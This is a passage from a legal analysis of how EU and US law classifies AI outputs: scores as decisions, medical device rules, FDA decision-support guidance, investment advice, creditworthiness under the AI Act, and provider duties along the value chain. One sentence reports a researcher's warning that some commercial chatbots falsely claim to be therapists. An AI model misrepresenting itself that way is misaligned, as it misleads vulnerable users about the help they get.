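In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU relied on how often a refusal followed a low score and did not ask what the banks would have done without the score. Suppose recruiters reject 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. The scores added 5 rejections if the recruiters would have rejected 90 of those applicants anyway, but 45 if they would have rejected only 50. The rejection rate is 95% in both cases, so under the Court's approach a scorer could be responsible for a "decision" that changed very little.

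California's test for human involvement concerns the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority. A person can analyse a file properly and still be swayed by a biased score, so an experiment that finds the score had a strong influence does not prove that human involvement was missing. Frequent overrides do not prove involvement either, because a recruiter can override a third of the recommendations without reading any CVs. Better evidence would be how long the recruiter spent on each application, which files she opened and whether her manager accepted her changes.

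Experiments also cannot determine when the law should treat a score as a decision. A legislature could accept that scores sway nearly everybody and still treat an informed reviewer as the decision-maker, because it wants a person to take responsibility. California's rules are compatible with that view. But under that approach they protect applicants only to the extent that the review is genuine, and the research gives regulators good reason to check that it is instead of accepting the employer's word.

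An employer could run such a check itself by withholding the scores from a random group of its recruiters and comparing their rejections with the other recruiters' rejections. The results would show how much product B influences its hiring. They could also prove that the employer draws strongly on the score, so few employers are likely to run the comparison unless a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

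## How medical and financial rules classify the same answer

A woman asks a general-purpose model what her rash suggests and whether she should move her savings into a particular fund. The model answers that the rash is most likely ringworm, which an antifungal cream usually clears, and that the fund suits her because she has a steady income and won't need the money for ten years. Laws on medical devices and investment services regulated both kinds of answer long before chatbots existed. Each body of law has its own tests, under which the same text can fall into a heavily regulated category or none at all.

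### When software becomes a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The evidence of that intention is much the same as under the AI Act, but it also includes the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses how well its claims are supported.

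The most detailed official explanation is the non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of representatives of the member states. Software for invoicing, e-mail or word processing is not a medical device, even if a hospital runs it. Neither is a "simple search" that retrieves records by matching search terms, but this exclusion does not cover a search that uses natural language processing and contributes to a medical purpose. Software that interprets or creates medical information can also be a device if it does so for a medical purpose.

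A model that names a likely cause for a rash interprets medical information, so the result depends on what the provider intends. Three products could give the ringworm answer:

- A general assistant whose provider makes no claims about health is probably not a device.
- A skin app that its vendor advertises for identifying rashes from photographs is a device.
- A text tool for family doctors, which suggests diagnoses from the findings they type in, is a device too, although a doctor decides what to do.

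The CJEU supported classifying the doctors' tool this way in 2017, in a case brought by the French trade body Snitem. It held that software that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device in respect of that function.

The Medical Device Coordination Group stresses that the risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a medical device. An assistant that misleads thousands of people about their rashes could therefore fall outside device law, while a little-used app that identifies only ringworm must comply with it from the first sale. Risk matters at the next step, when the manufacturer determines the device's class.

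### Rule 11 and the device's class

The Medical Device Regulation has four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 assigns software to them:

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Information that people use for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions | IIa |
| The same, if the decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
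| The same, if the decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa, or IIb for vital parameters whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

The rule covers information used to make a decision, so the skin app can't get into class I by leaving the decision to its user. A list of three possible causes would be enough to put it in class IIa. If the vendor limits the app to a few mild infections, the likely harm from an error is two weeks of using the wrong cream, which fits class IIa. If the vendor also claims that the app can tell a harmless mole from a melanoma, a false reassurance could let a cancer spread, which points to class III. The vendor can lower the class by claiming less, but a user who mistakes a melanoma for a rash may not know that the app isn't meant to assess it.

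The Commission proposed in December 2025 to rewrite Rule 11 in a way that would put more software in the lower classes.

### From device class to the high-risk tier

A medical device's class helps determine whether it falls in the high-risk tier under Article 6(1), the product route, because the class determines whether the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) answers questions about how the AI Act and medical device law fit together. According to Hogan Lovells' summary of it, the assessment counts only if a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale, carries it out under device law.

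A manufacturer can certify an ordinary class I software device itself, but needs a notified body from class IIa upwards. Rule 11 puts nearly all diagnostic software in class IIa or above, so both the skin app and the doctors' tool need a notified body, which makes them high-risk under the AI Act. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply to systems classified this way, so the vendor of the doctors' tool cannot avoid high-risk status by arguing that its answer merely prepares a doctor's assessment. High-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a device's class under the medical device rules.

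In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission treats an AI system as the product itself if the provider places it on the market independently, with its own intended purpose, and product law regulates it directly. A safety component is part of another product. A system that stops a robot when a person comes near is a safety component because it has a safety function. A system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A music recommender in a toy is not a safety component.

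The European Parliament and Council state in the preamble to the 2026 amendments that user assistance alone is not a safety function. This helps a manufacturer that adds a chat assistant to an ultrasound scanner to explain its menus, as long as a wrong explanation could not endanger a patient. It does not help the maker of the skin app, because the app is itself the product and doesn't have to be a safety component.

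Manufacturers can't change a product's risk tier by choosing an easier assessment procedure. Some product laws let them skip assessment by a notified body if they apply official technical standards that cover all the safety requirements. The European Commission still considers these products high-risk because the law has subjected them to stricter scrutiny, and it cites the new toy safety regulation in support.

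The legislators did offer relief from duplicate duties. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection. The AI Act's duties on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight can then be limited for the systems concerned. Machinery received broader relief. It moved to a separate part of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and AI requirements will be added to the machinery rules instead. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes the mechanism for medical devices as more limited. The skin app will therefore stay high-risk when the duties begin on 2 August 2028, though its vendor may have fewer separate AI Act duties to meet.

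### The US test for clinical decision support

US law also defines medical devices by intended use, but Congress excluded some software for clinicians in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exclusion in non-binding guidance, which it revised on 6 January 2026 and replaced with a further version on 29 January. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

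1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

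The skin app fails the first criterion because a holiday snapshot becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. If the app used the woman's description of her rash instead of photographs, it would still fail the third criterion, because she is a patient. The agency treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, although it chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk kinds.

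The doctors' tool has a better chance because it works on typed findings and its users are professionals. Until 2026 it would have needed to offer a list of options. According to Hooper Lundy, the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The FDA is choosing not to enforce the law in these cases, so the software still fails the third criterion and the agency could reverse its policy without Congress. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms and test results, and may give just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. Ringworm can look like eczema, so a careful vendor would show both.

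Urgency also affects how software is classified. The agency used to treat time-critical recommendations as failing the third criterion and now discusses them under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry can't review much. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the overall approach is unchanged and that the agency has still not said when a decision is time-critical. In the agency's examples, it would not enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but it would if the prediction covered the next 24 hours.

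### What independent review requires of a language model

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that vendors explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, which data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also identify the relevant facts about the patient and any missing information. In one of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device because clinicians can't see which variables influenced its recommendation or whether the validation data were independent. It is a device even though its users have time and training and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites.

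As with scores, a language model's explanation of its ringworm answer may not match how it reached the answer. The tool can partly avoid this problem by quoting a dermatology guideline and matching the patient's findings to each of its criteria. A doctor can then review the medical basis of the recommendation by checking whether the guideline supports the diagnosis, without relying on the model's explanation.

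That should largely satisfy the statute, which requires a reviewable basis for the recommendation and does not mention how the software works. It is less clear that it satisfies the guidance, under which the vendor would still have to describe the model's development and validation. A vendor that builds on another company's general-purpose model may know little about the training data. The FDA allows alternative approaches if professionals can carry out the review in practice. It is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and a link to a 90-page guideline that nobody opens would do little to address that concern.

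### How regulators treat general chatbots

The guidance is hard to reconcile with ordinary chatbots, which give patients medical recommendations every day. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots fell outside the agency's purview. The agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Intended use most plausibly explains the gap, because the agency's statement about patients concerns software with a medical purpose, and providers of general assistants do not claim one. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance concentrates on tools for professionals and largely omits consumer tools.

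According to MedTech Dive, the glucose sensors that Dexcom sells without a prescription have had a generative AI feature since 2024, which analyses users' readings and makes personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before launch. However, the FDA considers software a device if it uses glucose readings to calculate an insulin dose for a diabetic patient. Both products can use the same reading, and their classification depends largely on the vendor's medical claim.

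On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It assesses risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper sets out four levels of independence: non-directive information, output that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and full autonomy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency sees informing and directing as a continuum, and that a conversation can become more directive as it goes on. A chatbot might begin by explaining what ringworm is, then ask where the rash itches, and end by telling the user which cream to buy and that there is no need to see a doctor.

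This describes a chatbot better than a label fixed before the conversation starts. The agency also recognises that patients may be less able than clinicians to judge an output, which resembles the independent-review criterion. But the two dimensions rank the risks of products that are already devices, so they don't bring a general assistant into device law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two dimensions and insists on the same limit, that "device" must not include tools outside the statutory definition.

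FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal effect. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed in October (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of such devices because they believe the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

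### Information, recommendation and advice on a fund

EU financial law attaches more weight to the wording of an answer and to the person who receives it. Three versions of the fund answer illustrate the categories:

- "The fund holds shares in 1,500 companies and charges 0.2% a year" is general information. If an investment firm sends it to clients, it must be fair, clear and not misleading.
- "This fund is a good buy at today's price", in a newsletter for all readers, can be an investment recommendation under the Market Abuse Regulation. Its producer must present it objectively and disclose conflicts of interest. The regulation covers instruments traded on exchanges and similar venues, so it would apply to an exchange-traded fund but not to an ordinary fund that investors buy from its manager.
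- "You should move your savings into this fund, because you won't need the money for ten years" is investment advice under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services.

MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. Under an implementing regulation, the recommendation must be made to someone as an investor or potential investor and must concern an action such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument. The adviser must also either present it as suitable for that person or base it on their circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public is not personal. The statement "People with ten years to spare often buy share funds" is also not investment advice, because it names no particular instrument.

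The boundary is harder to apply to a chat. Suppose the assistant answers the woman's question with "yes, it's a good fund", without mentioning her circumstances. The answer isn't addressed to the public, so it doesn't fit the newsletter category well. It might still be advice, because she asked what to do with her own savings and could reasonably take "yes" to mean that the fund suits her. If the assistant had first asked about her income and plans, its answer would almost certainly be advice.

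A firm that provides investment advice professionally needs authorisation, with some exceptions. Before recommending the fund, it must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including her ability to bear losses), objectives and tolerance for risk. Using software does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this suitability assessment.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, confirmed in a May 2024 statement that existing investor protection rules apply when firms use AI. A firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers employees' use of public tools such as ChatGPT, with or without their managers' approval. If a bank adviser pastes the woman's details into an assistant and reads her the answer, the bank has given the advice.

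The AI Act regulates the same advice much more lightly. Annex III point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The European Commission excludes systems that classify customers to assess whether a product suits them, unless the classification is used in the credit assessment. The Commission also does not regard buying shares and other securities as an essential private service. An automated adviser can therefore be subject to some of the heaviest conduct duties in financial law and still not be high-risk under the Act. This is defensible if point 5(b) is meant to protect access to necessities, but a retired person who loses her savings after bad advice may be worse off than one who is refused a phone contract.

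### Creditworthiness and the fraud exception

A lender can also use the facts behind the fund answer. "Her income is steady and her savings cover ten months of expenses" supports investment advice in one product and a loan decision in another. Under point 5(b), an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose is to evaluate a natural person's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission describes creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to meet payment obligations. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so replacing "620" with "reliable" doesn't change the system's classification.

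The draft limits the entry to access to financial resources and essential services. It covers mortgages, ordinary loans, bank accounts, housing, electricity and telecommunications. It excludes premium credit cards, travel loans and credit for leveraged trading, but only if the provider shows that it intends the system solely for such services. It also excludes systems that assess companies. Sole traders are natural persons, but in one of the Commission's examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not covered if it uses only business data. Business and personal data will be hard to separate for a self-employed plumber with one bank account.

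Several tools used around a loan decision fall outside the entry. One only estimates the value of the collateral, and another monitors loans that the bank has already granted. A third helps applicants complete the form and shows them how particular answers may affect their chance of approval. It resembles the tool that suggests improvements to a candidate's own CV. A pricing system also falls outside the entry if it only uses a score that another system produced, but a product that both assesses creditworthiness and sets the price is high-risk.

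Point 5(b) has an express exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for forged identity documents, payslips and bank statements. The exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. It then holds even if a lender later uses the output to assess creditworthiness. Anti-money-laundering tools aren't covered by the exception, but they fall outside point 5(b) anyway unless they are functionally linked to a creditworthiness assessment and also intended for that purpose.

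The fraud-detection exception is generous because it takes a system outside the listed use altogether. The system then doesn't need the Article 6(3) exemption, so the rule that profiling defeats that exemption does not apply. A fraud detector can therefore profile every applicant and still avoid the high-risk tier and the duty to register.

A model might write "the salary on the payslip does not match the bank statement". In a forgery detector this is a fraud alert, and in a scoring tool it is a reason to lower the applicant's score. A lender may refuse the loan in either case. The passage on later use could let a vendor present much of its credit assessment as fraud detection, but the draft also treats systems that jointly influence a decision about an individual as one system. The two passages are consistent if the exception covers a separate fraud tool whose output the lender happens to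 consult, but not a fraud module that the vendor built into a scoring product. Data protection law may still treat the alert as a decision if lenders almost always refuse the people it flags.

### Different triggers for the same product

| Rule | Main trigger | Who receives the answer | Effect of professional review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | A medical purpose claimed by the manufacturer | Patients and professionals both count | Does not take the software out of device law |
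| US exclusion for decision support | Medical purpose, type of input and user | Only professionals | Necessary, along with the other criteria |
| Investment advice under MiFID II | A personal recommendation about a particular instrument | An investor, not the public | The firm remains responsible |
| AI Act, product route | A regulated product that needs third-party assessment | Follows product law | None |
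| AI Act, point 5(b) | Intended use to assess a natural person's credit | Usually a lender or another service provider | None |

Under both the device rules and the AI Act, a provider's claims matter more than what its model can do. The US and EU rules differ on how much reviewability matters. A well-documented tool that lists possible skin conditions for doctors can fall outside device regulation in the United States, but in the EU it is a class IIa device or higher and a high-risk AI system. Better explanations don't change the EU classification, although they help the vendor meet the resulting duties.

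Financial and medical rules also treat specificity differently. In finance, a general remark about a fund becomes advice when it is tailored to one client. US device law accepts recommendations based on a patient's own data, so personalising the ringworm answer is not a problem in itself. The law becomes stricter when the software gives one specific diagnosis or tells the doctor what to do.

A bank's assistant could fall into several categories in one conversation. Telling the woman that the fund suits her is investment advice but not a high-risk use. Explaining how her salary might affect a mortgage application is outside point 5(b). But if the bank has also configured the assistant to send its lending department an assessment of her ability to repay, the system is high-risk. The European Commission would limit the compliance assessment to that purpose. Medical device law divides products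 similarly, as the CJEU did in the Snitem case, and US law lets one product contain both device and non-device functions. Such divisions are harder to maintain when a hospital chains systems together.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

One objection is that general assistants can give the same answers without meeting these requirements. A start-up that sells the ringworm answer in a skin app needs clinical evidence and a notified body, while the provider of a much more popular assistant writes "not medical advice" and needs neither. According to MedTech Dive, a researcher at a 2025 FDA advisory meeting warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and a study found that nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health.

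Under EU medical device law, as under the AI Act, a disclaimer does not cancel the provider's other statements. An assistant advertised with "show me your rash and I'll tell you what it is" has a medical purpose even if its terms of service deny it. DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* goes further, arguing that regulators should treat a chatbot as a medical device if it performs even partly like one. It proposes considering how specific and personalised the recommendation is, how likely users are to act on it and whether an error can cause real harm. These criteria would be sensible in a new law, but they do not match the current one. The Medical Device Coordination Group rules out risk of harm as a criterion, and a provider that consistently makes no medical claim has a good case that its assistant is not a device.

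US law gives the regulator more discretion. A federal regulation defines intended use by the seller's objective intent, and the evidence for that intent can include a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as well as the seller's claims. A button for photographing skin, or a connection to the user's medical records, could therefore be evidence of a medical use even if the provider disclaims diagnosis. The regulator has so far left general chatbots alone, so this discretion is of little practical use to patients.

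A disclaimer is weakest in finance, because the definition of advice depends on the recommendation itself. In its 2023 supervisory briefing on the subject, ESMA considers that a statement such as "this is not advice" is unlikely to change the nature of a communication that presents a product as suitable for a particular client. An assistant that weighs the woman's income and recommends a named fund is hard to defend under the wording of MiFID II. Its provider could still argue that it offers a general text service and does not provide investment services as a business. ESMA has publicly responded to such tools mainly by warning investors, in 2025, that publicly available AI tools are neither authorised nor supervised and don't have to act in investors' interest. The warning is accurate, but it leaves people to check recommendations when they turned to the assistant because they couldn't judge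 the fund themselves.

Extending the financial approach to medicine would close the gap, but if every personal answer about a rash made an assistant a medical device, its provider would have to certify it for all of medicine or make it refuse such questions. Refusals would most hurt people who can't easily see a doctor. A narrower rule could cover functions that a provider builds or promotes for health, such as a symptom checker, and exempt occasional answers. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA has not said whether it would need new legal powers even for the ideas in its discussion paper, which concern products that are already devices.

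## When a customer gives the system a new use

An employer can license a general assistant whose supplier has excluded its use for recruitment, and have it rank job applicants anyway. Article 25 of the AI Act determines which company then has the provider's duties, and whether the supplier must help the employer meet them. The article applies to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, as do the deployer duties in Articles 26 and 27, so there are no decisions on it yet.

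### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if one of these rules applies:

- **Branding:** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing agency that sells product C under its own brand becomes the provider, although it can agree with the vendor to divide the duties differently.
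- **Modification:** it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- **Change of purpose:** it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A customer can change a system's purpose without changing the system technically. Article 25(3) separately makes the manufacturer of a regulated product the provider of its AI safety component if the component reaches the market under the manufacturer's name.

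An employer that becomes the provider takes on all of a provider's duties for high-risk systems, including the technical documentation and the conformity assessment. It can do the assessment itself for recruitment systems, but it has to know a good deal about how the system works.

### Substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment.

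In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) applies this definition to several invented cases. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies and regulators. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents. Microsoft sells general assistants, so it has an interest in the extent of suppliers' duties to their customers.

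In one case, a retailer buys a high-risk system that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. Promotion is a separate listed use, and the vendor did not test the system with the new data or feature.

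He also describes four milder changes and leaves their classification open. The definition goes some way towards settling them:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies. This is probably substantial, because the vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs and doesn't know how well it ranks accountants.
- The retailer regularly retrains the system on the past year's applications. This is not substantial if the vendor planned the retraining and the results stay within the limits it set. A larger drop in accuracy for one group of applicants could make it substantial.
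- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu. The vendor evidently expected customers to use the menu, but may not have assessed the values this retailer chose.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one that makes noticeably different predictions. The vendor remains the provider, but it may need a new assessment.

A new model can treat applicants differently from the old one even if its accuracy is the same. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain that models with similar overall accuracy can disagree about many individuals. They argue that the Act requires providers to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. On their reading, switching to a model that makes as many errors but rejects different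 people could affect compliance.

Vendors can influence how often their customers become providers by choosing how broadly to assess the system at the start. A broad assessment costs the vendor more but lets customers adapt the system more freely. If the assessment is narrow, customers are left to assess their own changes.

The definition of substantial modification is hardest to apply when one system depends on another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive estimates unlike those they were tested on, and may perform worse although nobody has changed them.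 Article 25(1) doesn't make anyone the provider of the combination.

### The duty to cooperate

When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider ceases to be the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the customer. In the 2026 amendment to Article 25(2), the European Parliament and Council specified that this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations in Article 16
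- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Schnurr had asked for this kind of detail before the amendment was final. It is still unclear how much new material a supplier must produce. The supplier of an assistant that wasn't high-risk had no duty to write the documentation that high-risk systems need, so it may have nothing suitable to hand over. The word "sufficient" suggests that the supplier may have to write more, but Article 25(5) protects its trade secrets.

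The supplier does not have this duty if it has "clearly specified" that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. In the original Act, this exemption mentioned only the obligation to hand over documentation. The amended version also mentions cooperation, which makes it harder for a customer to argue that the supplier must still answer questions or provide access.

Read literally, the release means that the whole paragraph does not apply, including the rule that ends the original provider's responsibility. A supplier that had forbidden high-risk use would then remain a provider of the modified system, while one that had allowed it would not. The legislators can hardly have intended this. The rest of the sentence is about cooperation and documentation, so the release should be limited to those duties.

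### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, even if nobody has changed the purpose of the system or its parts. The system's provider and each supplier must specify in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies. Free and open-source tools and components that are available to the public are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

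Schnurr (2026) argues in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the parties can't waive this duty but can decide how to cooperate. A supplier could decline requests that aren't needed to meet a specific legal obligation. The vendor of product C could ask what makes the model's performance deteriorate and which risks the supplier has tested for, but could not demand the supplier's entire research archive.

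The two companies can make an agreement only if they are in contact, and they may not be. For example, Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models, so a company that builds on Copilot may have no contract with OpenAI. Schnurr considers two arrangements for such cases. The builder could make an agreement with every company further up the chain, or each company could pass information to its own customer. He prefers the second because it follows existing contracts. It is more practical, but Article 25(4) mentions only agreements with the high-risk provider. OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft for this purpose would therefore depend largely on the contract between them.

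Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure duties adequately address responsibility spread across many companies. The Copilot example supports their doubt, because the builder can have a complete agreement with its supplier and still lack information that only the model's developer has.

### What model developers disclose

Annex XII sets out the minimum contents of the documentation that Article 53 requires model providers to give to companies building on their models. They include:

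- the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of system it can be built into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed for integration
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it

The list doesn't require error rates for particular uses, such as comparing CVs with job advertisements. A vendor has to measure those rates itself or obtain them through a written agreement.

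*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a yearly assessment, provides the best overall figures on what developers disclose. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition revised the indicators and added companies, but it also found that some developers had stopped publishing information they previously disclosed.

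| Developers | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs | 78 on average |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | 36 on average |
| Mistral, Midjourney and xAI | 15 on average |

Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how the models are used after release and the effects of that use. Most published test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much of the test material was already in the training data, so a vendor can't tell how much of a high score on a reasoning test is due to the model having been trained on that material.

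The index measures what developers publish. Developers give Article 53 documentation to companies that integrate their models, and it can be confidential, so a low score does not prove a breach. Wan and colleagues also finalised the scores soon after the Article 53 duties began, before October 2025. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored well above average, which may mean that paying customers can get more than the law requires, though a small vendor with a standard contract has less bargaining power.

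### What a deployer owes

An employer that doesn't become the provider has the lighter duties of a deployer. If it uses a high-risk recruitment system, it must under Article 26:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority
- make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and report risks and serious incidents
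- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- inform its workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace, and tell applicants that the system helps to make decisions about them

Article 27 also requires some deployers to do a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes who could be harmed, how, and what the deployer will do about it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A town council that uses product C must do the assessment, but a supermarket does not have to. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers can reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment.

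None of these duties requires the employer to prove the system's accuracy or document its design. The provider must do that, so it matters whether the law treats the employer as a provider.

### A recruiting tool built on an assistant

The CERRE paper on evolving systems describes a company that licenses a general assistant that its supplier did not put on the market as high-risk. The company connects to it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. It sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully designed prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate.

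Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the change-of-purpose rule, because the supplier intended the assistant for general use and the company uses it for recruitment. The result is much like product C, except that the customer built it.

The company can meet some of the requirements alone and needs help with others. The right-hand column draws on the categories of information that Schnurr suggests suppliers share:

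| Requirement | What the company can do itself | What it may need from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the shortlists with experienced recruiters' assessments | Known causes of poor performance and notice of updates |
| Risk management | Study how recruiters use the shortlists | Risks the supplier has identified and safeguards it has built |
| Data governance | Check the CVs and job descriptions it sends | Information on training data and the results of bias tests |
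| Record-keeping | Store prompts, shortlists and recruiters' decisions | Logs generated inside the assistant |

Testing the finished tool can show that it ranks older applicants too low, but may not show whether the cause is the prompt, the training data or a filter inside the assistant. The company can change only the prompt.

The relief from these duties for systems supplied before 2 December 2027 would cover the tool until its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this trigger as a substantial modification, and Recital 177 of the Act treats the two terms as equivalent in substance. If the company later used the tool for promotions without redesigning it, the change of purpose could therefore end the relief, although the rule itself mentions only design changes.

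### How the supplier's wording changes the result

The change-of-purpose rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, a supplier may make an assistant high-risk by marketing it for every use without consistent limits. If so, the rule does not apply to an employer that later uses the assistant to screen applicants. The employer remains a deployer unless it puts its own name on the assistant or substantially modifies it.

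If the supplier has consistently excluded high-risk uses, the assistant is not high-risk as supplied. The same employer becomes the provider by putting it to a high-risk use, and the exclusion probably also releases the supplier from the duty to help the employer.

| Supplier's materials | Tier of the assistant | Employer's role when it screens applicants | Supplier's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every team, with no consistent limits | High-risk, under the draft guidelines | Deployer | All the provider's duties |
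| For drafting and translating office documents, with nothing on high-risk use | Probably not high-risk | Provider | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |
| For the same office tasks, with a clear exclusion of high-risk uses | Not high-risk | Provider | None under Article 25(2) |

The employer uses the same software in the same way in all three cases, but the supplier's wording determines who must carry out the conformity assessment and whether the employer can demand help with it.

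The middle row shows the best result for an employer that wants to build a lawful recruiting tool, because the employer is the provider and can get the information it needs. But few suppliers will choose that wording, because a clear exclusion protects them from high-risk classification and the duty to cooperate, and has little downside unless they want to advertise to recruiters.

There is a reasonable case for releasing suppliers from duties when they have prohibited the customer's use. A supplier that does not want its assistant used for recruitment should not have to help customers who ignore its terms, and an employer that reads "do not use to assess applicants" has been warned and may be in breach of contract if it goes ahead. But the release also covers a supplier that knows thousands of customers ignore the ban and keeps collecting their fees. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*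 analyses duties in the value chain in terms of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. By those standards, such a supplier should keep some responsibility, because it profits from a use it can foresee and knows more than its customers about how the assistant works.

### Whether the text supports this reading

The Act's wording supports much of this distinction. The change-of-purpose rule applies only if the system has not been classified as high-risk and "becomes" high-risk through the customer's change. The word "becomes" excludes a system that was already high-risk.

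The word "classified" is less clear, because a supplier that markets its assistant for everything may have wrongly concluded that it is not high-risk. The employer still becomes the provider if "classified" refers to the supplier's conclusion, whereas it remains a deployer if the word refers to the correct legal result. The second reading fits Article 6 better, since a system is high-risk when it meets the conditions, whatever its provider thinks. That reading also stops a supplier from passing on its duties by misclassifying its product. In practice, however, the employer would have an assistant that nobody had assessed for recruitment and no suitable instructions to follow, at least until an authority intervened.

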